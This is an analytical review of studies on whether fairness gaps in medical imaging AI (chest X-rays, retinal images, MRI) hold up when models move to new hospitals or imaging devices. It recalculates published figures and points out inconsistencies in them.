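Effusion is more than six times as common in the Stanford images as in the Spanish ones, and statistical tests also found differences between the datasets' images. None of the conditions that would guarantee an unchanged fairness gap is likely to hold. Only the Boston and Stanford datasets record race, so every outside result about race comes from Stanford.

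### Demographic shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern in the training data that helps a model predict the label but has no clinical basis. Earlier research had shown that neural networks can tell a patient's age, sex and self-reported race from a medical image far better than radiologists can. A disease model might therefore infer a patient's demographic group and use it as a shortcut in its diagnosis.

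Yang and colleagues measured how much demographic information a trained model encoded by freezing it and fitting a logistic regression to predict the patient's group from the values in its last internal layer. A higher AUC for this "probe" meant stronger encoding. The ordinary models encoded all four attributes.

A model can encode a patient's age, race or sex without using it. But models that encoded an attribute more strongly also tended to have larger fairness gaps. The correlation between encoding strength and the fairness gap was 0.82 for age in predicting "No Finding", 0.71 for race in predicting effusion, and 0.59 for sex in predicting pneumothorax.

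Age can help a model predict a disease that is more common in some age groups than in others. In the Boston data, 22.9% of the images from the oldest patients show an enlarged heart, compared with 6.8% from the youngest, according to the preprint of the study, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Suppose some sign on an X-ray is five times as common in patients with an enlarged heart as in others. The table shows the correct probability, calculated for this reference, that a patient with that sign has an enlarged heart.

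| | Aged 18–40 | Aged 80–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Share with an enlarged heart, Boston | 6.8% | 22.9% |
| Probability given the sign, Boston | 27% | 60% |
| Share with an enlarged heart, Stanford | 9.1% | 17.9% |
| Probability given the sign, Stanford | 33% | 52% |

At a threshold of 50%, a model that has learned the Boston pattern flags the older patient and clears the younger one, although their X-rays show the same sign, so it will miss more of the young patients who have an enlarged heart. At Stanford, where age matters less, its estimates are too low for young patients and too high for old ones.

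It is debatable whether this should be called a shortcut. In Boston, the higher estimate for the older patient is correct, and Pfohl and colleagues would expect even the best model to have unequal error rates. Yang and colleagues accept that an attribute can be a cause of disease, as sex is for breast cancer, and that a model should not ignore it in such cases. To test whether differences in prevalence explained the gaps, they also made every disease equally common in all groups of the test set. Some gaps shrank, but significant ones remained.

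In the Boston data, ordinary models missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between the oldest and youngest patients. Methods such as GroupDRO and DANN closed that gap with a similar AUC. But for "No Finding", models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger differences in calibration between groups (correlations from −0.45 to −0.85) and worse precision.

The same pattern appeared in 6,800 retinal images, where the false-negative rate for retinopathy differed by 43 percentage points between age groups and by 3 points between the sexes. In skin images, the gaps were under 2 points. Yang and colleagues tested only the X-ray models on outside data.

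### Accuracy and fairness outside Boston

For each combination of task and attribute, the team correlated the models' results in Boston with their results on the merged outside data. The correlation for overall AUC was high in every case. For the fairness gap, it ranged from 0.98 (effusion and age) to −0.50 (pneumothorax, with sex and race together). Of these 16 correlations, five were negative, three were positive but below 0.5, and eight were higher.

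A developer could safely choose the effusion model with the smallest age gap on the original data, but doing the same for pneumothorax would tend to select a model with a larger gap on outside data. The negative correlation for pneumothorax is fairly uncertain, though. Its published p-value implies a sample of about 30 models, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.73 to −0.17 (calculated for this reference, treating the models as independent).

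Yang and colleagues drew a Pareto front of AUC and fairness gap for the Boston results, but models on that front often did worse than others on the outside data, for example in detecting enlarged hearts when fairness was measured across racial groups. The front accurately showed the trade-off in Boston but would have misled a developer who used it to choose a model for other hospitals.

A high correlation for AUC means that the models kept their order, but their performance can still fall. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven standard network designs on each of four public X-ray datasets and tested them on the other three. DenseNet-161 trained on the Stanford data had an AUC of 0.848 on Stanford images but only 0.561 on Boston images. When it was trained on the Boston data, its AUC fell from 0.879 on Boston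 images to 0.501 on Stanford images, which is no better than guessing.

Losses that large are hard to reconcile with the results of Yang and colleagues, whose better models also had satisfactory AUCs on outside datasets. Rafferty and Rajan used a single random start, and similar networks sometimes gave very different results. Their Stanford-trained models scored from 0.54 to 0.88 on the Spanish data. Some of the losses may therefore come from unstable training rather than the change of hospital.

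They also kept each model's original thresholds, as a hospital might. Many models then flagged almost every image. One model trained on the NIH images had an average sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity of 0.1% in Boston. Such a model is useless, but it misses almost nobody in any group, so the gap in false negative rates between groups must be close to zero.

### Splitting the gap at a new site into its parts

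Yang and colleagues also proposed a way to see how a gap at a new site arises. It needs only the error rates of two groups at both sites. The gap at the target is

target gap = (group 1's rate at the target) − (group 2's rate at the target).

Each group's rate at the target equals its rate at the source plus the change caused by the move. Substituting these sums and collecting the two source rates gives

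**target gap = source gap + change in group 1 − change in group 2.**

The formula is an arithmetic identity, so it holds for any performance measure and any pair of sites. It shows which group's results changed, but not why.

The main published example runs counter to the rest of the study. The team trained an ordinary "No Finding" model on the Stanford images and tested it in Boston. At Stanford, it wrongly cleared ill women and ill men at almost the same rate. In Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

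The published figures do not add up. The source gap is given as −0.1, but −0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8 is 3.0, not 3.2. Rounding could explain the difference only if all four figures were at the very edge of their rounding ranges, so a wrong sign is more likely. If women's rate at Stanford was 0.1 points higher than men's, the sum is exactly 3.2. In either case, almost the whole gap arose from the move, and removing the tiny gap at Stanford would have made almost no difference.

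The last two rows of this table show the same formula applied to two moves from the previous section. They were calculated for this reference from Schrouff and colleagues' accuracy figures.

| Move | Group 1 and group 2 | Source gap | Change in group 1 | Change in group 2 | Target gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray model, Stanford to Boston (false positives) | Women, men | 0.1 | +3.9 | +0.8 | 3.2 |
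| Intensive-care model, general to heart units (accuracy) | Men, women | 1.4 | +1.5 | +0.2 | 2.7 |
| Skin model, US to Australia and New Zealand (accuracy) | Aged 18–29, aged 65–89 | 0.7 | −1.0 | −21.6 | 21.3 |

The gap between groups grew for all three models after the move, but only the change in each group's performance shows which patients got worse results. The X-ray model performed worse for both sexes, the intensive-care model for neither, and the skin model mainly for older patients.

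Yang and colleagues chose thresholds separately for each dataset to maximise the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct. If they also did this for the outside data, part of the rise in errors in the X-ray example may come from the new threshold. Normal X-rays make up 10% of the Stanford images and 40% of the Boston ones, so a threshold fitted to the Boston data would probably clear more patients of both sexes.

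Across other tasks and attributes, a significant part of the fairness gap on outside datasets arose because the model's performance changed by different amounts for different groups when it was moved. Yang and colleagues conclude that reducing this difference matters as much as reducing the gap on the original dataset. That is difficult to do in advance, because the performance changes in the formula depend on results from the outside dataset.

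### Choosing a model by what it encodes

Since the gap in Boston was a poor guide, the team looked for a better one among the other Boston measurements. They first dropped every model whose AUC was more than 5% below that of the best ordinary model. They then tried eight selection rules, each of which picked the model with the highest or lowest value of one measurement in Boston. For comparison, an "oracle" rule used the outside data to pick the model with the smallest gap there. Each rule's score was how much larger its model's outside gap was than the oracle's, averaged over 42 settings.

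Picking the model that encoded the least demographic information gave a smaller average gap on outside datasets than picking the model with the smallest gap in Boston. This held whether the team measured the encoding by the probe's accuracy or by its AUC. A separate comparison gave a consistent result. Among the models with the smallest Boston gap from each training method, the one from DANN, which removes demographic information, did best on outside datasets.

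The 42 settings are less varied than they sound. The number matches the available labels exactly if Stanford contributes 16 settings, the NIH, Spanish and Vietnamese datasets 8 each, and SIIM 2. On that count, which was worked out for this reference, 34 settings concern age or sex, and all 8 that involve race come from Stanford. Results in some settings must also be very noisy, because the Vietnamese dataset has only about 44 images of a collapsed lung, and patients over 80 account for about 5% of all its images.

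The published p-value for the winning rule, about 10⁻⁹³, exaggerates the strength of the evidence. The test used cannot produce a value below roughly 10⁻²⁴ when it compares two sets of 42 results. It must have compared the 1,000 random resamples drawn for each rule, and drawing more resamples can make such a p-value as small as desired. The result is better read as an average tendency across five datasets, with many of the settings sharing the same trained models.

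The ranking of models could also depend on the probe. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tried to predict patients' sex from the internal features of six models trained on X-rays paired with text. For one of them, MedCLIP, a linear probe reached an AUC of only 0.59, but a small neural network reached 0.94. The features encoded sex, but mostly in a form that a linear probe could not detect. Yang and colleagues used a linear probe, so some of the models that appeared to encode little may have encoded a good deal.

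### When removing demographic information can help

The rule also seems to conflict with a mathematical result. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) proves that removing information about a patient's group from a model's internal features, as DANN does, cannot be both effective and harmless when the test data follow the same distribution as the training data.

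They divide what an image shows into features caused by the disease and features caused by the attribute. In skin images, for example, the lesion belongs to the first kind and the surrounding pigmentation to the second. A dataset is "unbiased" in their sense if the attribute's features add nothing to the prediction once the disease's features are known. Bias can arise because the disease looks different in one group, because it is more common there, or because doctors label that group differently. The proof then has three steps:

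1. Removal is effective only if ordinary training would have encoded the attribute. Ordinary training does that only if the attribute helps to predict the label, so the training data must be biased.
2. Removal is harmless only if the attribute does not help to predict the label in the test data, so the test data must be unbiased.
3. Data from one distribution cannot be both biased and unbiased.

The argument assumes an ideal model, with unlimited data, that keeps exactly the information it needs, and it doesn't include an estimate of how large the loss will be. Within those limits, it fits the Boston results of Yang and colleagues. Age helps predict an enlarged heart there, so removing it must cause some loss, even if the AUC barely changes.

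The proof does not rule out a benefit at a new hospital, where the link between group and disease may differ. Jones and colleagues tested this with 660 training runs on X-rays, skin images and retinal images. They biased one group's training data by removing cases, altering the images or changing the labels, then tested the models on unaltered data.

Removing demographic information helped only when the images had been altered so that the disease looked different in one group, and that group was easy to recognise from the images. Accuracy then improved for the disadvantaged group without falling for the other. The method offered little benefit when the bias was in the disease prevalence or the labels. When the group was hard to recognise, the method substantially reduced accuracy in both groups, perhaps because the model could not discard demographic information without also discarding signs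 of disease.

The selection rule of Yang and colleagues may still fit with this finding, even though disease prevalence differs so much between their datasets, because the two studies measured different things. Jones and colleagues measured each group's accuracy, while Yang and colleagues compared selection rules only by the gap between groups. A model can have a smaller gap without being more accurate for any group, a problem called levelling down. Requiring a good AUC in Boston makes this less likely but does not rule it out, because a model with a good overall AUC can still miss more patients in both groups at a particular threshold.

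The studies also created their shifts differently. Jones and colleagues introduced one known bias at a time, and they acknowledge that artificial biases are unlikely to capture the complexity of real hospitals, which differ in many ways at once. Their results are therefore better evidence about when removal can work than about how often it will work in practice.

### Race encoding in Rad-DINO

A more recent study casts doubt on the link between encoding and unfairness. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) left Rad-DINO, a large general-purpose X-ray network, unchanged and trained small add-on models, or adapters, to recognise eight findings in MIMIC-CXR images. The most powerful adapter combined features from four of the network's layers, and the team tried four different sets of layers.

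| Layers used | AUC for identifying Black patients | AUC for pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Early (2, 3, 4, 5) | 0.880 | 0.839 |
| Late (9, 10, 11, 12) | 0.951 | 0.852 |
| Split (2, 3, 11, 12) | 0.945 | 0.842 |
| Even (3, 6, 9, 12) | 0.946 | 0.855 |

Gupta and colleagues found the largest performance differences between subgroups in the early layers, which encoded race most weakly. The correlations of Yang and colleagues would suggest the opposite. But the "even" set, which encoded race strongly, also produced some of the largest differences, so weaker encoding did not consistently go with larger differences. The simpler adapters showed no clear pattern either. Gupta and colleagues conclude that fairness has to be checked directly for each task, because neither encoding nor overall accuracy predicts it.

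Several design differences could explain the disagreement, but the most important is probably the fairness measure. Yang and colleagues compared error rates at a threshold, while Gupta and colleagues compared each subgroup's AUC with the overall AUC. A demographic shortcut may work by raising or lowering all the scores in one group, which changes the group's error rates but not its AUC, as in the earlier scanner example. The Rad-DINO study could therefore miss the kind of unfairness that a shortcut is most likely to cause.

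The test sets also differed. Gupta and colleagues resampled theirs so that each disease was equally common in every subgroup, which removes one source of unequal results. Yang and colleagues did this only in a side analysis, where some of the gaps between subgroups shrank.

The differences between the models may also matter. In the Rad-DINO study, changing layers altered much more than the encoding of race. Early layers mostly capture simpler features and gave a lower AUC for several diseases, so the larger gaps there may come from poorer recognition of disease. Even the weakest encoding of race was strong, with an AUC of 0.88 for identifying Black patients, and sex was almost perfectly recognisable at every level. Yang and colleagues included methods designed to remove such information, so they may have covered a wider range of encoding strengths. They also trained 216 models for each combination,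 while the Rad-DINO study compared six in total.

Finally, the Rad-DINO study used images from a single hospital and did not examine age, the attribute with the largest gaps in the other study. Its results challenge the claim that models with stronger encoding of demographic attributes have larger gaps at the original hospital, but it did not test whether weak encoding predicts smaller gaps at a new one. Testing that would require running similar models at another hospital and comparing their error rates at realistic thresholds. For now, it is reasonable to choose the model with the weakest encoding when models are otherwise similar, but results by group at the new site are still needed.

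### Hospital signatures and unreliable labels

Besides demographic shortcuts, a model can learn to rely on features that reveal which dataset an image came from, instead of signs of disease. Rafferty and Rajan trained a network to tell which of four X-ray collections an image came from, and it was right about 98% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Scanners, image processing and printed markers probably give each collection a recognisable look.

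Models can also rely on signs of treatment. Sourget and colleagues compared results for collapsed lungs with and without a visible chest drain, a common treatment for the condition. Five of the six models did better when a drain was visible, and the sixth was no better than chance at recognising a collapsed lung. Patients without a drain are often the ones who still need a diagnosis, so a test set in which many patients have drains makes a model look more useful than it is. If two groups differ in how often they already have a drain when the X-ray is taken, models that rely on the drain could also perform better for one group than the other.

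Label quality is a more basic problem. Software extracted most of the labels from radiologists' written reports, and it can misread a phrase like "no evidence of pneumonia" as a diagnosis. Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to check 120 images from each of the Boston and Stanford collections. One agreed with 52% of the Boston labels and the other with 59%. They agreed with about half of the Stanford labels. For collapsed lungs, agreement was between 20% and 40%.

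These figures are not error rates for the whole collections, because the sample had equal numbers of six labels, which gives difficult diagnoses more weight than they have in the full data. The two radiologists also disagreed on about one image in five. But the written reports usually supported the radiologists over the software, including at Stanford for 64 of the 70 images on which at least one radiologist rejected the label.

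Wrong labels can make a model seem to perform differently in two patient groups when it performs equally well in both. In a hypothetical example calculated for this reference, a model detects 90% of ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones in each group. In group A, 90% of the patients labelled as ill really are ill, but in group B only 60% are. Measured against the labels, the model's sensitivity is 82% in group A and 58% in group B, and this 24-point gap comes entirely from the labels. If the next hospital's labels were equally reliable for both groups, the gap would disappear even if the model stayed the same. Rafferty and Rajan did not report label errors by patient group, so it is unknown how much of the published gaps comes from label errors.

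Rafferty and Rajan also compared subgroups within each dataset, and found that DenseNet-161 did worst for patients under 40 in the Stanford and Spanish data, and for those over 65 in the NIH data. They attribute such differences to the small numbers of these patients in the training data, but this can't be the full explanation, because the model also did worse on majority groups in the Spanish data. Women make up 53% of that sample, but the AUC was 0.913 for women and 0.958 for men. Patients over 65 make up 63%, and their AUC was 0.824, compared with 0.966 for patients aged 40–64.

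## The same patients photographed with two retinal devices

The X-ray tests at outside hospitals could not separate the effect of a new machine from the effect of new patients. Tian, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *FairDomain*, came closer by collecting two kinds of eye image from each patient. They report that fairness "significantly deteriorates" when a model moves from one kind of image to the other. But in their tables, the fairness gaps grew in some tasks, and in others they shrank, partly because the model had almost stopped working for everyone.

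### Two images of each patient

The patients attended a large eye hospital of Harvard Medical School between 2010 and 2021. Each has two images. One is an en face image, a flat front view computed from a three-dimensional optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, and the other is from scanning laser ophthalmoscopy (SLO). Tian and colleagues used the en face images as the source because specialist eye clinics take them routinely and more of them are available. The SLO images were the target.

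There are two datasets, each with 8,000 patients for training and 2,000 for testing. The first is for recognising glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Its patients are 72.5% women, 14.5% Black, 8.7% Asian and 4% Hispanic. If the test set has the same mix, it includes about 290 Black, 174 Asian and 80 Hispanic patients.

The second dataset is for outlining parts of the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The disc has a hollow centre, the cup, surrounded by a rim of tissue. Doctors compare the sizes of the cup and the disc to judge the risk and progress of glaucoma. Tian and colleagues scored the outlines of the cup and the rim with the Dice coefficient. This is twice the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the sum of their areas, and it runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match).

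Since every patient has an image from each device, the source and target have the same mix of ages, sexes and races and the same frequency of glaucoma. The glaucoma labels are also the same, because they come from visual field tests, not the images. Of the shifts that Castro and colleagues describe, only acquisition shift remains.

The comparison is slightly less controlled for the outlines. The OCT machine's software drew the true outlines on its own scan, and a second program then aligned them with the SLO image. Medical experts judged about 80% of these alignments successful. Any misalignment that the experts missed would lower the Dice score on SLO images even if the model's outline was right.

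Switching between en face and SLO images is also a much larger change than replacing one scanner with a similar one, because different physical methods produce the two kinds of image. The results are therefore closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary equipment upgrade would produce.

### The equity-scaled score

Tian and colleagues used a scaled score, which they call equity-scaled:

**equity-scaled score = overall performance ÷ (1 + summed subgroup deviations)**

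A subgroup's deviation is the absolute difference between its performance and the overall performance. If every subgroup matches the overall performance, the deviations sum to zero and the score equals the overall performance.

For glaucoma on en face images, the overall AUC was 0.803. It was 0.788 for Asian patients, 0.730 for Black patients and 0.815 for White patients. These differ from the overall AUC by 0.015, 0.073 and 0.012, which add up to 0.100. Dividing 0.803 by one plus this sum, 1.100, gives 0.730, the score in the published table.

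The formula can reward levelling down, where accuracy falls for the better-served group and nobody gains. In an example calculated for this reference, a model is right for 90% of one group and 80% of another group of the same size. Overall accuracy is 85%, the deviations sum to 0.10, and the score is 0.773. If accuracy in the better-served group falls to 80%, the score rises to 0.800. The score also depends on the number of groups, because each one adds a term to the sum, so a score by race, with three groups, is not comparable with a score by sex.

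### Did the gaps grow on SLO images?

The best test of the claim uses the baseline models, which Tian and colleagues trained on en face images and applied to SLO images without adjustment. The table shows all nine combinations of task and attribute. The summed deviations are this reference's own calculations from the published group results.

| Task | Attribute | Overall, en face | Overall, SLO | Summed deviations, en face | Summed deviations, SLO | Gap |
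|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup outline (Dice) | Sex | 0.888 | 0.700 | 0.003 | 0.018 | Grew |
| Cup outline (Dice) | Race | 0.888 | 0.700 | 0.022 | 0.040 | Grew |
| Cup outline (Dice) | Ethnicity | 0.888 | 0.700 | 0.019 | 0.023 | Grew |
| Rim outline (Dice) | Sex | 0.861 | 0.495 | 0.008 | 0.021 | Grew |
| Rim outline (Dice) | Race | 0.861 | 0.495 | 0.050 | 0.028 | Shrank |
| Rim outline (Dice) | Ethnicity | 0.861 | 0.495 | 0.019 | 0.011 | Shrank |
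| Glaucoma (AUC) | Sex | 0.803 | 0.537 | 0.010 | 0.002 | Shrank |
| Glaucoma (AUC) | Race | 0.803 | 0.537 | 0.100 | 0.057 | Shrank |
| Glaucoma (AUC) | Ethnicity | 0.803 | 0.537 | 0.079 | 0.038 | Shrank |

Performance fell in every case, but the gap grew in only four of the nine. The paper also reports a second measure of overlap for the outlines, which changed in the same directions.

This may not contradict the paper's claim, which rests on a chart of group disparities. Neither the chart's caption nor the text defines disparity, and whether the claim holds depends on the definition. If the deviations are divided by overall performance, four gaps grow, three shrink and two stay almost the same. If the glaucoma deviations are instead divided by the model's margin over guessing (AUC minus 0.5), the race deviations rise from 33% of the margin to 154%, and the sex and ethnicity deviations rise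 too. These figures were also calculated for this reference. So the claim could be true of some measure of disparity, but it does not hold in general for the deviations in the paper's own fairness score.

The glaucoma gaps shrank because the model's predictions were close to random for everyone (AUC 0.537), much as in the earlier coin-toss example.

| Group | AUC, en face | AUC, SLO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
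| Asian | 0.788 | 0.555 | −0.233 |
| Black | 0.730 | 0.511 | −0.219 |
| White | 0.815 | 0.524 | −0.291 |

The gap narrowed because performance fell the most for White patients, and no group's performance improved. This levelling down came from the change of device, not from an attempt to make the model fairer. The equity-scaled score did reflect the drop, falling from 0.730 to 0.508, because its numerator is overall performance.

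The outlines are more informative, because the model still worked to some extent. In the same patients, the change of device widened the racial gap for the cup but narrowed it for the rim, the tissue next to it. For the cup, Black patients had the best outlines on en face images (Dice 0.901, compared with 0.886 for White patients), and their score fell the least on SLO images (to 0.731, compared with 0.694). For the rim, Black patients had the worst outlines on both kinds of image, but the gap shrank because Dice fell to about 0.5 for all groups.

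Many of these differences are small, and the published tables have no confidence intervals. If half of the roughly 80 Hispanic test patients have glaucoma, an AUC of 0.73 for that group has a 95% margin of error of about 0.11 either way (calculated for this reference). The change in the ethnicity gap, from 0.079 to 0.038, could easily be due to chance.

The ethnicity results for the outlines also seem to have swapped column headings. About 91% of the patients are non-Hispanic, so their average should be almost the same as the overall average. For the cup on en face images, the overall Dice was 0.888, but the table gives 0.906 for non-Hispanic patients and 0.887 for Hispanic patients. For those figures to be right, the 6% of patients with unknown ethnicity would have to average about 0.60, which is implausible. Swapping the headings would not change the summed deviations, but it would reverse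 which group is worse off.

The tables are also of limited use to a clinic because they report only AUC for glaucoma, not the share of ill patients missed at a fixed threshold, which changed most in the earlier scanner example. They also include no model trained on SLO images. If SLO images contain less information about glaucoma, part of the fall would remain even for a model built for them.

### What adaptation changed

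Tian and colleagues then tried two kinds of remedy. Domain adaptation trains the model on labelled en face images together with unlabelled SLO images. Domain generalisation uses only en face images and is meant to make the model robust to changes not present in its training data.

They also designed an addition called fair identity attention. It converts a patient's attribute, such as race, into a set of numbers and compares these with the features of each part of the image. Parts that match well get more weight, and the weighted features are added to the original ones. This lets the model use different signs for different groups, but a clinic has to supply the patient's attribute every time it uses the model.

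The table shows selected results for outlines on SLO images. The summed deviations by race were calculated for this reference. CBST and DAFormer are existing methods, and the paper adds its own attention module to DAFormer.

| Method | Cup, Dice | Cup, deviations | Rim, Dice | Rim, deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.700 | 0.040 | 0.495 | 0.028 |
| CBST, adaptation | 0.791 | 0.027 | 0.702 | 0.121 |
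| DAFormer, adaptation | 0.804 | 0.024 | 0.332 | 0.018 |
| DAFormer with attention, adaptation | 0.810 | 0.018 | 0.531 | 0.018 |
| DAFormer, generalisation | 0.798 | 0.039 | 0.676 | 0.096 |
| DAFormer with attention, generalisation | 0.810 | 0.031 | 0.689 | 0.085 |

For the cup, all these methods improved the outlines and narrowed the racial gap at least slightly. For the rim, the gap is a poor guide to which method is best for patients. CBST more than quadrupled the deviations, yet Dice rose by 0.220 for White patients, 0.178 for Black patients and 0.154 for Asian patients. DAFormer with adaptation had a smaller gap than the unadapted model, but its rim outlines were worse for all three groups.

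Adding the attention module to the same method raised overall performance and the equity-scaled score in all 18 comparisons (three attributes, three tasks and two kinds of remedy), though sometimes by only 0.002. The summed deviations fell in nine comparisons, stayed the same in three and rose in six, by this reference's calculation from rounded figures. The module therefore improved performance more reliably than it reduced gaps. With adaptation, however, its rim outlines were far worse than those of CBST, even by the equity-scaled score (0.521 compared with 0.627 for race).

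Glaucoma is the clearest case of a score rising while the gap widened. The best existing method there was IRM, a form of domain generalisation. In the comparison by race, adding the attention module raised IRM's overall AUC from 0.672 to 0.696 and its equity-scaled score from 0.666 to 0.671, but the summed deviations also rose, from 0.009 to 0.036. Tian and colleagues present this as evidence that the module reduces disparities, although it did not reduce them here. No group's AUC fell, however. It rose by 0.011 for Asian patients, 0.016 for Black patients and 0.008 for White patients.

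By ethnicity, the choice is harder:

| Method | Overall AUC | Non-Hispanic | Hispanic | Equity-scaled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.537 | 0.539 | 0.501 | 0.517 |
| IRM | 0.672 | 0.677 | 0.558 | 0.601 |
| IRM with attention | 0.674 | 0.680 | 0.580 | 0.614 |
| G2DM | 0.616 | 0.616 | 0.602 | 0.607 |

IRM with attention has the best equity-scaled score, but G2DM, another generalisation method, would do slightly better for Hispanic patients. That difference of 0.022 is far from certain because the test set has so few Hispanic patients. None of these models came close to the AUC of 0.803 on en face images, so a clinic that has only SLO images would still need a better model.

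### Original and reconstructed images

Four other studies changed the device or the way it produces images. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues, 2026) compared original images with versions rebuilt by AI. *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) moved models between MRI scanners of two strengths. *From Canon to Nikon* (Tang, 2026) compared two desktop retinal cameras, and *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) switched from clinic cameras to handheld ones. Only the first study compared images of the same patients.

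| Study | Change | Same patients? | Gaps between patient groups reported after the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wohlrapp and colleagues | Original to reconstructed X-rays and MRI scans | Yes | Yes |
| Zong and colleagues | 1.5-tesla to 3-tesla brain MRI | No, different datasets | Yes |
| Tang | Canon to Nikon retinal camera | No | No |
| Li and colleagues | Clinic to handheld retinal camera | No | No |

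Reconstruction software turns noisy data, such as a low-dose X-ray or a fast MRI scan, into a clearer image. US regulators have cleared more than 80 devices that use AI for this. Wohlrapp and colleagues added simulated noise to existing images, rebuilt them with three types of software, and gave the results to diagnostic models trained on the originals. Every comparison used the same patients and labels.

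For chest X-rays, the average AUC over 12 findings was 0.85 on the originals and 0.83 to 0.84 after reconstruction at a medium noise level. Fairness changed more. The team measured the largest difference between groups in either the false-negative or the false-positive rate, for each of the 36 combinations of finding and software:

| Attribute | Gap grew significantly | Gap shrank significantly |
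|---|---|---|
| Sex | 8 of 36 | 0 |
| Age | 4 of 36 | 8 |
| Race | 0 | 0 |

About two of 36 such tests would be significant by chance, so the results for sex and age probably reflect real changes, although tests on the same patients are not independent. The lack of significant changes for race is weaker evidence, because some racial groups were tiny, such as the 176 patients in the dataset who were American Indian or Alaska Native.

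Across all tasks, including tumour diagnosis on brain MRI, the median sex gap rose by 24%. The gap initially averaged only about 0.05 for the diagnostic tasks, so an increase of that size is roughly one percentage point. Some individual gaps, however, changed by about five points of sensitivity or specificity, which would matter in a large screening programme. On the 501 brain scans alone, the researchers found no significant change for any attribute.

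This is better evidence about fairness than the glaucoma results in *FairDomain*, because the diagnostic models still worked well. Here, too, the direction of change depended on the attribute. Sex gaps tended to grow, while age gaps more often shrank. However, the noise was simulated, and real equipment may degrade images in other ways.

The researchers also trained the reconstruction software to equalise the diagnostic model's error rates, which cut the median rise in the sex gap from 24% to about 8%. Most of the original gaps remained, and the researchers recommend working on the diagnostic model first.

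### From a 1.5-tesla to a 3-tesla MRI scanner

*MEDFAIR* is a benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing methods. Zong and colleagues trained more than 7,000 models on ten medical image datasets to compare ordinary training with ten other methods, most of them designed to reduce bias. They measured fairness in two ways: the gap in AUC between the best-served and worst-served groups, and the AUC of the worst-served group, which can't be improved by making the model worse for other groups. None of the ten methods was significantly better than ordinary training, either on the original data or on new data.

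One of their tests took models trained to recognise Alzheimer's disease on brain scans from 1.5-tesla machines and applied them to scans from 3-tesla machines, which have a stronger magnetic field. With ordinary training, overall AUC stayed fairly stable, going from 91.2 to 89.5 points in the age comparison and from 81.4 to 84.3 in the sex comparison. The gaps between age groups and between sexes almost disappeared, so a gap can shrink after a change of device without the model becoming useless. The table shows the gaps in AUC points for ordinary training and three of the other methods.

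| Method | Age gap, 1.5 T | Age gap, 3 T | Sex gap, 1.5 T | Sex gap, 3 T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.04 | 0.18 | 3.02 | 0.24 |
| Separate classifier for each group | 0.56 | 6.22 | 10.38 | 0.18 |
| GroupDRO | 17.21 | 0.91 | 2.22 | 0.41 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 7.42 | 11.63 | 7.47 | 8.92 |

Training a separate classifier for each age group gave the smallest age gap on the original scanner, but one of the larger ones on the new scanner. GroupDRO went from the largest age gap to one of the smallest. The age gap shrank for seven of the 11 methods, and the sex gap shrank for ten.

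These improvements cannot be attributed to the scanner, because the two datasets have different mixes of patients. Men account for 53% of the 1.5-tesla scans but 35% of the 3-tesla scans, which come from only 80 patients. The paper does not report whether any patients appear in both datasets.

The 1.5-tesla test set, with about 110 scans, is also too small for firm conclusions. The AUC for one sex has a 95% margin of roughly 12 points either way (calculated for this reference), and a fall in the sex gap from 3 points to almost zero is well within that margin. Another table in the paper gives the original sex gap for ordinary training as 24.9 points. That can't be right, because the worst-served group had an AUC of 78.5, and a gap that large would put the other group above 100.

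### Desktop and handheld retinal cameras

The other two studies don't settle the question of group gaps, but they show how unevenly a new camera can affect a model. Tang used a Brazilian dataset of 8,524 patients, in which about 65% of the images came from a Canon camera and the rest from a Nikon. Tang trained simple classifiers on the Canon images, using features from a general retinal network, and then tested them on images from both cameras.

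| Task | AUC, Canon | AUC, Nikon |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy | 0.940 | 0.946 |
| Macular oedema | 0.952 | 0.952 |
| Age-related macular degeneration | 0.976 | 0.909 |
| Hypertensive retinopathy | 0.864 | 0.690 |
| Haemorrhage | 0.804 | 0.569 |

The result for haemorrhage suggests that the new camera was harmful, though its 95% interval on Nikon images is wide (0.451 to 0.716). A hospital that tested only for diabetic retinopathy would miss this sign of harm.

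Performance on a different camera also depended on the classifier. For grading the severity of diabetic retinopathy, Tang chose the classifier that did best on Canon images. Its agreement with the specialists' grades fell from 0.692 on Canon images to 0.527 on Nikon images, where 1 is perfect agreement. Another classifier, using the same features at the same image resolution, scored lower on Canon images (0.635) but reached 0.705 on Nikon images. As with the X-ray models, results at the source were not enough to choose the best model for the target.

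Image quality may explain part of the difference between the cameras. Specialists rated 18.6% of the Nikon images inadequate, compared with 8.8% of the Canon images, mainly because the camera had not captured the right area of the retina. The patients differed too, so the study can't separate the effect of the camera from the effects of the patients or the staff who operated it.

A refurbished Canon costs about twice as much as a Nikon, so Tang is concerned about equity: poorer clinics may be more likely to have the Nikon, on which some models fail. The concern is plausible, but the study reports no results by patient group and no data on which clinics use which camera.

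Li and colleagues studied a larger change, from the desktop cameras in the same Brazilian dataset to handheld cameras in a separate one. Their method, CAPRA, is meant for hospitals that lack records of patients' age or sex, or of the camera used. It estimates these from the image and uses the estimates to look for groups in which the model fails. CAPRA's balanced accuracy for grading diabetic retinopathy was 80.2% on the desktop images and 69.1% on the handheld ones. A simpler version of the method did slightly better on the desktop images (81.6%) but worse on the handheld ones (66.8%).

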